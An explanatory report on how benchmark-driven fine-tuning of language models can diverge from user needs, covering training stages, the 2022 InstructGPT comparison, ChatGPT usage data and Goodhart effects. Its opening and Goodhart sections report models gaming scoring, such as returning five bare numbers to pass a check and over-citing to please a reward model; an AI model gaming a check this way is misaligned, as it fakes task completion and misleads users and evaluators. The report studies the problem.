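# Benchmark-driven fine-tuning and user needs: why language models tuned to score well on tests can fail the people who use them

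## How benchmark scores enter the making of a language model

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to written requests. Developers train, compare and choose models partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is a proxy, a quantity measured or optimised in place of the real goal, which here is usefulness to the people who will work with the model. A model can score well without being useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, returned only a string of five numbers, and passed the test.

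### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens to pretrain its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the models in unusual detail, and their data and intermediate versions are public. Most developers do not publish these. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reported in November 2024 that none of the developers of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, had released the data from their later training stages. Much of what follows therefore relies on Olmo 3 and its predecessors, and commercial practice may differ.

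A pretrained model continues text, which is different from doing what someone asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces this difference by training the model further on example prompts paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned this way on about 13,000 prompts. The thinking version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on more than two million examples, and other models wrote many of the answers.

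InstructGPT also made reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) widely known. People compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Many developers now use a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

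The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2024. A program checks each answer, and the result is the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's answer with the correct answer. For an instruction with conditions, the Olmo 3 checker gives 1 if the answer meets every condition and 0 otherwise.

### What a benchmark consists of

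A benchmark has items, a scoring rule, and a way of adding up the results. MMLU, for years the best-known example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Developers then average scores across benchmarks, which can hide large differences between them. In Lambert and colleagues' comparison, the smallest Tülu 3 model averaged 65.1 over twelve tests, but scored 87.6 on school arithmetic and 29.1 on factual recall. Qwen 2.5 7B, a rival model of similar size, had a slightly higher average (66.5) but scored lower on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (74.7 against 82.4). Someone who needed a model to follow precise instructions would have picked the worse of the two by relying on the average.

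Scores also vary when the same model repeats a test. The Olmo 3 team ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models and found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU. A one-point lead therefore means very little on GPQA, though it is meaningful on MMLU.

There are three usual ways to score an item. The one that uses the fewest resources is to check the response for an exact match with a stored answer, or to check it with a program. A program can run code against test cases or check conditions such as "mention the word 'abrakadabra' at least 3 times", an example from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark IFBench.

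Human preference is a suitable measure for requests that have no single right answer. People see two answers and pick one, and the developer reports a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. A win rate depends on who is choosing, and Ouyang and colleagues said that theirs mostly reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

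An AI judge is a language model that compares or marks answers in place of people. AlpacaEval, a common test of general chat, produces its win rates this way. AI judges are available at any hour and cost much less than people, but different judges can reach different verdicts. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues averaged the marks of three judges when they compared leading models.

Ease of grading partly determines which tasks become tests. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark is a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in several hours. The newsletter calls this recipe obsolete because models now score near the ceiling on tests such as GPQA. But developers relied on scores from such tests for years, and much of what people ask of a model, such as advice, drafts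 and long projects, never fit the recipe.

### Four points at which developers use scores

Benchmark scores influence a model well before anyone publishes them. Developers use them to choose training data, design rewards, pick among candidate models, and decide what to release and how to advertise it.

The choice of data is the least visible of these. For the SFT stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took a base set of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time, trained a model on each combination and compared the scores. Adding examples of precise instruction following, written around invented personas, raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on one coding test from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every source helped on at least one test, so the team included some of each in the final mixture. At this stage, they judged a source useful if it raised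 a score on their list of tests. They chose pretraining data similarly, using small trial models and substitute measures for the tests on which small models do no better than chance.

Benchmark scoring rules can enter training through the reward, because a checker that grades a benchmark can also assign rewards. The Olmo 3 team took some of the conditions in its reward data from IFEval. When it trained on IFEval alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores, so it mixed in other tasks, including chat graded by an AI judge. This worked for the main training run. But when the team later ran the mixed training of its larger thinking model for about three times as long, the IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. AlpacaEval is also a proxy, so the drop does not prove that users lost anything, but someone had to decide which of the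 two scores mattered more.

Developers then choose among checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. They seldom know the best training settings in advance, so they try several. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the team ran SFT at four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and used its benchmark suite to find the best candidates. It then put informal "vibe-test" questions to each candidate before deciding, which suggests that it did not consider the scores sufficient. The final version from this stage was a weighted blend of two checkpoints.

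The evidence on release and advertising comes from outside the laboratories. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and found 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Developers also described the same benchmark as a measure of different skills, sometimes from one release to the next. Baack and colleagues conclude that these scores serve more as flexible material for a story of progress than as standard measurements. Their data cover only what companies chose to show, which is probably a small part of what they measured, so little can be learned from them about how much a score counts when a company decides whether a model is ready.

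Outside comparisons give developers another reason to raise benchmark scores. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, rated instruction following solely by IFBench's constraint scores.

### Training on a score and selecting by one

These uses optimize for a score to very different degrees. Training on a score means using the scoring rule's output to update the model's weights. RLVR does this, usually with new prompts instead of the benchmark's own items. When developers select by a score, they make several models without using it, then keep the one that scores highest.

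Scores can shape a model far more through reinforcement learning than through selection among finished models. A developer who keeps the best of four finished models learns from the test only which one to keep, which is at most two bits of information. The longer Olmo reinforcement learning run lasted 2,300 steps, and at each step the rewards on a new batch of answers changed the weights. If an odd kind of answer earns full marks, selection will favour it only if one of the candidates already gives such answers, whereas training can make it common even if the model rarely gave it at first.

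Choosing data by score falls somewhere in between. The score affects the weights only indirectly, through the examples that raised it. But a team that runs dozens of trials makes dozens of choices based on the same few tests, so selection can also overfit, meaning that the choices suit those tests more than the skill behind them. To see how far this had happened, Lambert and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided their decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not examine while building the models. IFEval was in the development set, and IFEval-OOD, a new test with different constraints, was in the unseen set.

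### What a user wants, and Goodhart's law

User intent is what a person wants from a request, whether or not they state it. It can be divided into three levels. If a nurse asks for a cover letter of under 200 words, the literal instruction is to write a letter within that limit. The unstated expectations include that the letter should not invent qualifications and should suit a hospital. The result the nurse wants is an interview. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar division: explicit intentions, such as following instructions; implicit ones, such as staying truthful; and the broader aim that a model should "help the user solve their task".

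The scoring methods measure some of these levels better than others. Yoon and colleagues divide an instruction into a request, which is the task, and constraints, which are the conditions on the answer. Instruction following means doing the task while respecting the conditions. A program can count the words in the nurse's letter, so the word limit is a verifiable constraint. The program cannot measure response quality, such as whether the letter is decent, or how well the answer serves the underlying request. A human rater or an AI judge can form an opinion on both, and on some of the unstated expectations. To learn whether the letter led to an interview, someone would have to ask the nurse weeks later.

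So every score leaves out part of the intent, and this matters more when people are trying to raise the score. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular, more absolute form in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. This report uses "Goodhart's law" to mean the tendency Goodhart described, because neither he nor Strathern specified how much pressure it takes to weaken the link between a measure and what it is meant to measure, or how quickly that link weakens.

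"Benchmaxxing" is the current informal term in AI for pushing up benchmark scores for their own sake, and it is usually an accusation. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), Nick Heiner attributed much of the gap between scores and useful capability to incentives and poor methodology, but said that trustworthy evaluation is still possible.

### Why developers use benchmarks anyway

A developer with a new checkpoint needs to know within hours how it compares with last week's checkpoint and with a competitor's model. A benchmark provides that comparison, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the test and argue about the result. Benchmarking is much cheaper than having a panel of people judge every candidate, but the expense is no longer trivial. Testing took between 10 and 20% of the computing budget while the Olmo 3 team was developing its recipe for thinking models, which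 write at length before they answer.

Benchmarks have become the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes, and a new method is justified largely by beating the best earlier score. Critics of benchmarks tend to overlook that they can also show when a favoured approach is no better than a simpler one. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, recalls a 1987 speech test by the US defence research agency DARPA in which the most advanced AI systems failed to beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. The result helped dry up funding for years. In 2012 a neural network publicly beat every rival at classifying images on another benchmark, ImageNet, and money and researchers came back.

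Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, and asks why benchmarks still drove progress. He argues that a model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its exact accuracy on another, but that the ranking of models tends to stay the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a noisy data set designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. A benchmark can therefore help a developer choose the better of two designs even if its results are misleading in almost every other respect.

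Hardt doubts that language models enjoy the same protection. Nobody outside the laboratory knows what data a model was trained on, so a weaker model may have been better prepared for the test. On popular benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding some weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models. Nathan Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3, thinks the problem starts earlier, with the choice of what to measure. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". Hill-climbing here means raising a score through a series of small improvements.

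## Tuning on NLP datasets against tuning on user prompts: the 2022 comparison and the mismatch of tasks

A benchmark covers only the tasks its makers put in it. If people mostly want other things from a model, a developer can raise its score without leaked answers or formatting tricks and still do little for them. The best-known evidence comes from a March 2022 paper in which Ouyang and colleagues tuned some copies of GPT-3 on public research datasets and others on material closer to what OpenAI's customers asked for, then had people compare the answers.

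### How FLAN and T0 turned datasets into instructions

By 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had published many datasets. Most were for a single task, such as translation or deciding whether a film review is positive, and included the correct answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used 62 of these datasets to teach a general model to follow instructions. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates by hand to turn its entries into requests.

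A translation dataset, for example, pairs "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." Neither sentence tells a model what to do, so the template adds the instruction:

> Please translate this sentence to French: "{sentence from the dataset}"

During training, the model received the completed request and learned to produce the French sentence. When the answer was one of a few labels, Wei and colleagues also added the word OPTIONS and a list of the labels, because there are many ways to say "yes" and they wanted the model to use the listed one. A few templates reversed the task, so that the model wrote a film review instead of classifying one.

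The Google team called the resulting model FLAN. Sanh and colleagues published T0 in the same year, using the same approach with a different selection of datasets and style of instruction. Researchers use both names for the data as well as for models trained on it.

FLAN did well on its makers' own test. Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, trained on all but one cluster, and tested on the one left out. FLAN has 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights), fewer than GPT-3, but it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in the prompt. Scores on the left-out clusters generally rose as the team trained on more clusters. A version trained on pairs of inputs and outputs without instructions did much worse, so the instructions mattered.

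Every left-out cluster, though, was another group of research datasets. A FLAN model that had not been tuned on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) still did it well. That is real generalisation, but only from one kind of benchmark task to another. The test did not include everyday requests, such as writing a bedtime story or replying to an awkward email.

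### The comparison on customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, separately on FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They tried more than one training setting for each dataset and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on their reward model, so the FLAN and T0 models in the final test were the versions most likely to please the human judges. For FLAN, the reward stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so longer training would probably not have changed the outcome.

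OpenAI compared them with two of its own models of the same size. The SFT model had been trained only on the 13,000 or so example prompts, and InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF. The models answered prompts that customers had sent through OpenAI's API, the interface outside developers use to access its models. None of these customers had contributed prompts to the training data. Labellers then chose between the answers.

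| Model | How often labellers preferred it to the SFT model | How often they preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% | – |
| FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| T0 | 26.8% | 79% |

The margin of error is about 2 points either way for the comparisons with the SFT model and 4 points for those with InstructGPT.

In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues call the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the SFT model. That is hard to reconcile with the win rates, since labellers preferred the SFT model roughly seven times in ten, and the results section omits the word "slightly". "Slightly" may refer to the scores out of seven that labellers also gave each answer, since a small but consistent difference in scores can produce a high win rate.

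Both models still scored higher than plain GPT-3, and about as high as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of worked examples in its prompt, so training on public datasets did make the model more useful to these customers. But a million of these examples helped less than the 13,000 of another kind used to train the SFT model, although that model went through its examples 16 times.

### Why the public datasets fell short

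Ouyang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can mark, mostly classification and question answering, and to some extent summarisation and translation. Contractors sorted a large set of customer prompts by type, and the results below show that customers wanted other things. The examples paraphrase prompts that the researchers invented to resemble real ones.

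| Type of request | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Answer as a sarcastic chatbot called Marv |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
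| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 and explain |
| Other | 3.5% | Look something up on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Say what the moral of a supplied story is |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18% of the prompts (the table's figures add up to 18.5%), while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. A program can't score a generated text like the bear story by comparing it with a stored answer, because there isn't one.

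The second explanation is that public datasets seldom contain the variety of inputs that real people come up with, even for the types of task they cover. A customer's request for the moral of a story is a closed question, meaning one about a supplied text. So is a reading-comprehension question about which age group was the second largest in a city, but only this second question has an answer that a program can check. Another of the invented prompts, "Who was the best human who ever lived?", counts as open question answering, and no answer key could settle it.

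The experiment cannot separate these explanations because Ouyang and colleagues report the results only for all prompts together. If the FLAN model had matched the SFT model on classification and question answering and lost only on stories and brainstorming, the choice of tasks would be the more likely explanation, whereas losing on every type of prompt would suggest variety.

### Usefulness and benchmark score as weighted averages

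The first explanation can be written as a short formula. Sort all requests into types, and let q(t) be the average quality of a model's answers to requests of type t. Let u(t) be the share of users' requests that belong to that type, and b(t) the share of the benchmark that does. Then, adding up over all types,

usefulness: U = Σ u(t) × q(t)

benchmark score: B = Σ b(t) × q(t)

Both averages contain the same qualities. They differ only in the weights.

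Suppose a round of training improves a model by 10 points on classification and question answering and makes it 3 points worse at everything else. These tasks made up 18.5% of customers' prompts in 2022, so the model would get about 0.6 points worse for the average customer (0.185 × 10 − 0.815 × 3). If the same tasks make up 80% of the developer's benchmark, the developer would see a gain of 7.4 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3).

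These numbers are invented, and a small change in them can reverse the result. If the loss on other tasks were 2 points instead of 3, customers would gain about 0.2 points. In general, when a model gains g points on the favoured tasks and loses l points on the others, users are worse off if the favoured tasks make up less than l / (g + l) of their requests. In the example, that threshold is 3/13, or about 23%.

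Under the formula, U cannot fall if training makes a model better at some tasks and worse at none, whatever the weights. A mismatch of tasks can make progress look bigger than it is, but it can turn progress into decline only if getting better at some tasks makes the model worse at others. Such trade-offs do happen. InstructGPT got worse on some public datasets while labellers rated its outputs higher. But the FLAN and T0 models did better than plain GPT-3 on customers' prompts, so they are not a case of decline.

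The results suggest that a developer who picked training data by benchmark score could end up with a model that customers like less. This assumes that the FLAN and T0 models would have beaten the SFT model on tests that resembled their training data. They probably would have, but the paper's table of benchmark results covers only GPT-3, the SFT models and InstructGPT, so it compares FLAN and T0 with the SFT model only on customers' prompts.

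The second explanation, lack of variety, breaks the assumption that the two averages share the same q(t). A model may be better at a benchmark's questions than at users' questions of the same type. If qB(t) is its quality on the benchmark's items and qU(t) its quality on users' requests, the gap between score and usefulness has two parts:

B − U = Σ [b(t) − u(t)] × qB(t) + Σ u(t) × [qB(t) − qU(t)]

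The first sum comes from the mix of tasks, and a developer can remove it by reweighting existing tests, if tests exist for every type. The second comes from differences within each type, and only better test items can reduce it. Suppose a model gets 90% on a benchmark's open questions but handles only 60% of users' open questions well. Open questions make up 12.4% of use, so this gap would make the score 3.7 points too high even if the benchmark's mix of tasks matched use exactly.

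Critics of NLP leaderboards had raised related complaints before 2022. In *Utility Is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) used an idea from economics to treat a leaderboard as a consumer who values only accuracy. People who run a model also care about its size, speed and energy use, and may accept slightly lower accuracy to improve them. A model that makes this trade is worth nothing on a leaderboard if it does not beat the top score. In the terms used above, q(t) leaves out part of what makes an answer worth having.

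Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) went further in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objecting to the use of a few influential benchmarks, such as ImageNet for images and GLUE for language, as measures of general ability. Each contains a limited and partly arbitrary set of tasks, so a claim about general ability lacks construct validity (the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure). The objection also applies to how the tasks are weighted, because nobody can set weights for a list of everything a general model might do. Both papers argued mostly from principle, whereas Ouyang and colleagues counted what people had asked for and compared models on those requests.

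### How far the 2022 result reaches

The comparison gave OpenAI's models an advantage because the prompts came from customers who were already using earlier versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a web page for trying out the API. These customers had presumably learned to write requests those versions handled well. Ouyang and colleagues saw that this could be unfair to GPT-3, so they repeated the comparison with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had written for it and got much the same result. For FLAN and T0, they report results only on the InstructGPT prompts. The customers were also an unusual group. Most had come off a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees, and over 96% of the data was in English.

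Many of the labellers who judged the answers had also written the example answers or ranked outputs for the training data, and people may well prefer answers that resemble their own. This is less of a worry because a second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But neither group consisted of the customers, so labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what its author wanted. When they compared answers, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

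The head-to-head results of 78% and 79% mix two effects, because InstructGPT differed from the FLAN and T0 models in both its data and its preference training. The SFT model is a fairer comparison because it had no preference training. Labellers preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. By this rough measure, changing the data helped nearly as much as RLHF did.

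The SFT model, however, was tuned mostly on prompts from labellers rather than users. Labellers wrote 11,295 of its 12,725 training prompts, and customers supplied the other 1,430. Few customers sent instructions to GPT-3 when the project began, so OpenAI had to pay people to write some. Labellers invented some of these prompts freely and based others on use cases from applications to the API waiting list. The team also made several prompts from a single instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. Customers' prompts are the majority only in the later stages, where they make up 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all of those for reinforcement learning.

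So the fair comparison is between public datasets and a small set of varied instructions, most of which hired writers composed with users in mind. The answers also differed, because FLAN and T0 reuse those in the datasets, while the SFT model learned from answers that people wrote for the purpose. The experiment supports the view that open-ended instructions with human answers were better training material than reformatted datasets. It cannot show how much of the benefit came from knowing what real users ask, since Ouyang and colleagues did not compare a model trained only on customers' prompts with one trained only on invented ones.

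According to the 2022 paper, people also want models to do the tasks in public NLP datasets, and the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both those datasets and user prompts.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape …* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger, later experiment that varied the training data systematically. The researchers trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. In the main comparison, they trained each model on 1,000 examples from one of ten datasets and tested it on twelve benchmarks. Alpaca and UltraChat, two general collections of instructions and conversations, raised most scores. Three subsets of FLAN lowered most scores, with the exception of Natural Questions, a factual question-answering test whose training questions are part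 of FLAN.

This agrees with the 2022 result that general instructions make better training material, but it complicates the simple version of the weighted-average account. Training on classification and question answering mostly lowered benchmark scores here, though it should have raised them if benchmarks overweight those tasks. Harada and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how poorly the base model predicts the training text, was a better guide to improvement than similarity of subject matter between the training data and the test. Text with lower perplexity led to larger gains. A developer who trains on benchmark-like tasks may therefore make a model less useful without raising its benchmark scores.

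The study was limited to small models, few examples per dataset and the parts of FLAN that consist of questions and multiple-choice items. The models' size may explain some of the harm, since Wei and colleagues had already found that training on FLAN's tasks made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. But size cannot explain all of it, because Alpaca helped the same small models. Harada and colleagues also measured success by benchmarks, two of them tests of chat, and no users took part.

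### What people ask for now

The customers of 2022 had signed up to try a programming interface. In November of that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which attracted a far wider public with other needs. *The Shifted and the Overlooked* (2023), by Siru Ouyang and colleagues (a different team from InstructGPT's), was an early attempt to compare these needs with research tasks. It examined conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share online and found that users often asked for help with design and planning, tasks that NLP research had largely neglected. However, people who publish their conversations are hardly typical users.

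Better data came from OpenAI. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, drew one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, and no human read them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories and sorted the 202,590 conversations into OpenAI's categories.

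| Topic | Chatterji and colleagues, mid-2025 | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, December 2022 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 28.8% |
| Seeking information | 24% | 22.0% |
| Writing | 24% | 21.5% |
| Technical help | 5% | 8.5% |

The agreement is striking for two such different groups, although it is probably due partly to the shared categories and a classifier from the same company. The order has also been fairly stable. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 guidance, writing and information seeking were still the largest categories, while images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

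Chatterji and colleagues distinguish information from guidance. Information is factual and should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Guidance depends on the person, such as a training plan for someone with a particular goal and level of fitness. A benchmark's answer key can list the qualifying times, but to include a training plan the benchmark would also have to describe the runner, and even then several plans would be right.

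Requests for information and technical help, which on a generous count suit automatic scoring, made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. Guidance and writing made up 53%. The mismatch is still large for any benchmark that consists mainly of questions with stored answers, but it is smaller than the 2022 figures suggest. Under the 2025 weights, the imaginary model that gained 10 points on easily scored tasks and lost 3 on the rest would be about 0.8 points better for users, not 0.6 points worse. The two studies' categories do not line up exactly, so the difference does not prove that benchmarks have come to fit their users. But whether a given task mix favors such a model can depend on the population and the year. Information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025.

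The choice of product matters even more. Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming, while The Decoder reported that coding was still the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. Given these shares, an update that made a model 10 points better at coding and 1 point worse at everything else would leave the average ChatGPT user about half a point worse off and the average Claude user almost 3 points better off. A coding benchmark could therefore be a reasonable guide for Anthropic's customers but a poor one for OpenAI's.

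Both percentages also leave out much of the work people do with these models. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that the company's public figures exclude business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and so probably understate business and technical use. People who judge benchmarks by consumer chat logs will underrate the tests that matter to companies.

Broad categories can also hide a mismatch. In about two-thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji and colleagues counted, users asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise, translate or otherwise rework text they supplied. A test of writing new essays misses most of this category. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, used surveys and usage data to identify six abilities that people commonly rely on, then looked for benchmarks that measure them. They found no major benchmark for two of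 the six, reviewing someone's work and putting data into a structured form. The weight b(t) for such a task is zero, so a model can get much better or much worse at it without any change in its scores.

Real requests also come with more context than test items do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 conversations in which users expressed feelings or reflections, a category that had grown to about a fifth of the total. Nearly all of these contained a request, and the personal details determined what a good answer would be. One user in Brazil pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role they were preparing for and a health condition that made it difficult. A defensible answer to a test item on the verse alone would be of little use to this user.

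Conversations within the same category also differ in language. The InstructGPT data was almost entirely English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Pakistani sample, translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic, at 7.2% of conversations. An English-only benchmark could match the worldwide shares of guidance, writing and information perfectly and still represent only a minority of users.

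Even a careful match would not last, because people change what they ask for. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also found that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar widening, from a narrow set of uses towards sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude's ten most common tasks accounted for a smaller share of use in February 2026 than three months earlier (19% compared with 24%, according to The Decoder). As use spreads over more tasks, a benchmark must include more of them to cover the same share of requests.

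The weights also depend on whether turns or conversations are counted. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about tutoring or health averaged 3.13 turns and translations 1.35. Counting turns instead of conversations therefore more than doubles the weight of tutoring relative to translation. Neither count measures importance. Someone who asks what a newly prescribed medicine does has more to lose from a bad answer than someone who says hello, but each sends one message.

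Outside researchers have little chance to improve these estimates because a handful of companies hold the data on real use, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), and the public collections lean towards casual use. Outside benchmark makers who want to match users' needs have to rely on categories the companies chose, or on volunteers.

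## Why optimising a score weakens its link to the goal

Even if a benchmark had realistic items and the same mix of tasks as users' requests, its scores would become a less reliable guide to how well a model serves users once developers began to optimise for those scores. This is Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some of these effects only inflate the score, while others can make the model worse.

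### Regressional effects

No score is a perfect measure, so anyone who selects models with high scores also selects for the errors that raised those scores. If a company tests twenty chatbots on 100 customer questions and buys the one that does best, the winner is probably a good chatbot that also had some luck with the questions, so it will probably score lower on the next 100.

We can find the size of the effect by calculating the expected usefulness of a model with a given score, s. Let U be a model's usefulness and E the error in measuring it, so that the score is S = U + E. Assume that U and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero, so that zero stands for an average model.

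Split U into a part proportional to the score, kS, and a remainder, U − kS. Choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with S, which requires

k = Cov(U, S) / Var(S)

Because the error is independent of usefulness, Cov(U, S) is simply Var(U), and Var(S) is Var(U) + Var(E). When variables are jointly normal, uncorrelated ones are also independent, so knowing the score tells us nothing about the remainder, and its expected value stays at zero. That leaves

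expected U given S = s:  s × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E))

If usefulness and error have equal variances, a model chosen for scoring 3 has an expected usefulness of 1.5, half its score. On a better test, whose error has a third of the variance of usefulness, a score of 3 implies an expected usefulness of 2.25. On a worse test, whose error has three times the variance of usefulness, it implies 0.75.

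The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected usefulness. If two models score 3 and 2 on a test where both variances are 1, their expected usefulness is 1.5 and 1. The lower scorer has a 31% chance of being more useful, but someone who has only the scores can do no better than pick the higher one. Garrabrant makes the same point in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that first proposed the four types. If usefulness falls while the score rises, another mechanism must therefore be involved.

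For this reason, some people doubt that regressional effects belong under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the name suggests things going unexpectedly wrong, whereas these effects may be only the error that comes with any imperfect measure. It concedes that people tend to underestimate this error even when two quantities are highly correlated.

It is also the easiest effect to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means shrinking every score by the fraction above. A developer who does not know the variances can use one test to choose a model and another, with independent errors, to estimate how good it is. The unseen benchmarks that the Tülu 3 team set aside served as this second test. The correction matters more when there are many candidates, because the error in the winner's score tends to grow with their number. The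 same effect inflates the top scores on leaderboards.

### Extremal effects

A proxy can be accurate for ordinary answers but misleading for unusual ones. Extremal effects occur when optimisation pushes a model beyond the range in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Suppose labellers compare answers that cite between zero and five sources, and usually prefer the ones with more. A reward model trained on these comparisons gives higher scores for more citations. After enough training against it, the language model cites forty sources in answer to a simple cooking question, although the labellers never compared answers with more than five.

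Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which a proxy that tracks the goal over one range can fail outside it. The proxy may be too simple. If the benefit of each extra citation shrinks gradually, a straight line fits well from zero to five citations but badly at forty. The relationship between the proxy and the goal may also change at some boundary. If a website cuts off answers after 500 words, a reward model trained on shorter answers can score all of its training examples correctly and still give higher scores to answers that readers never see in full.

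*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to foresee because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases, and data from before the change may contain no sign of it.

### The 2022 experiments on reward models

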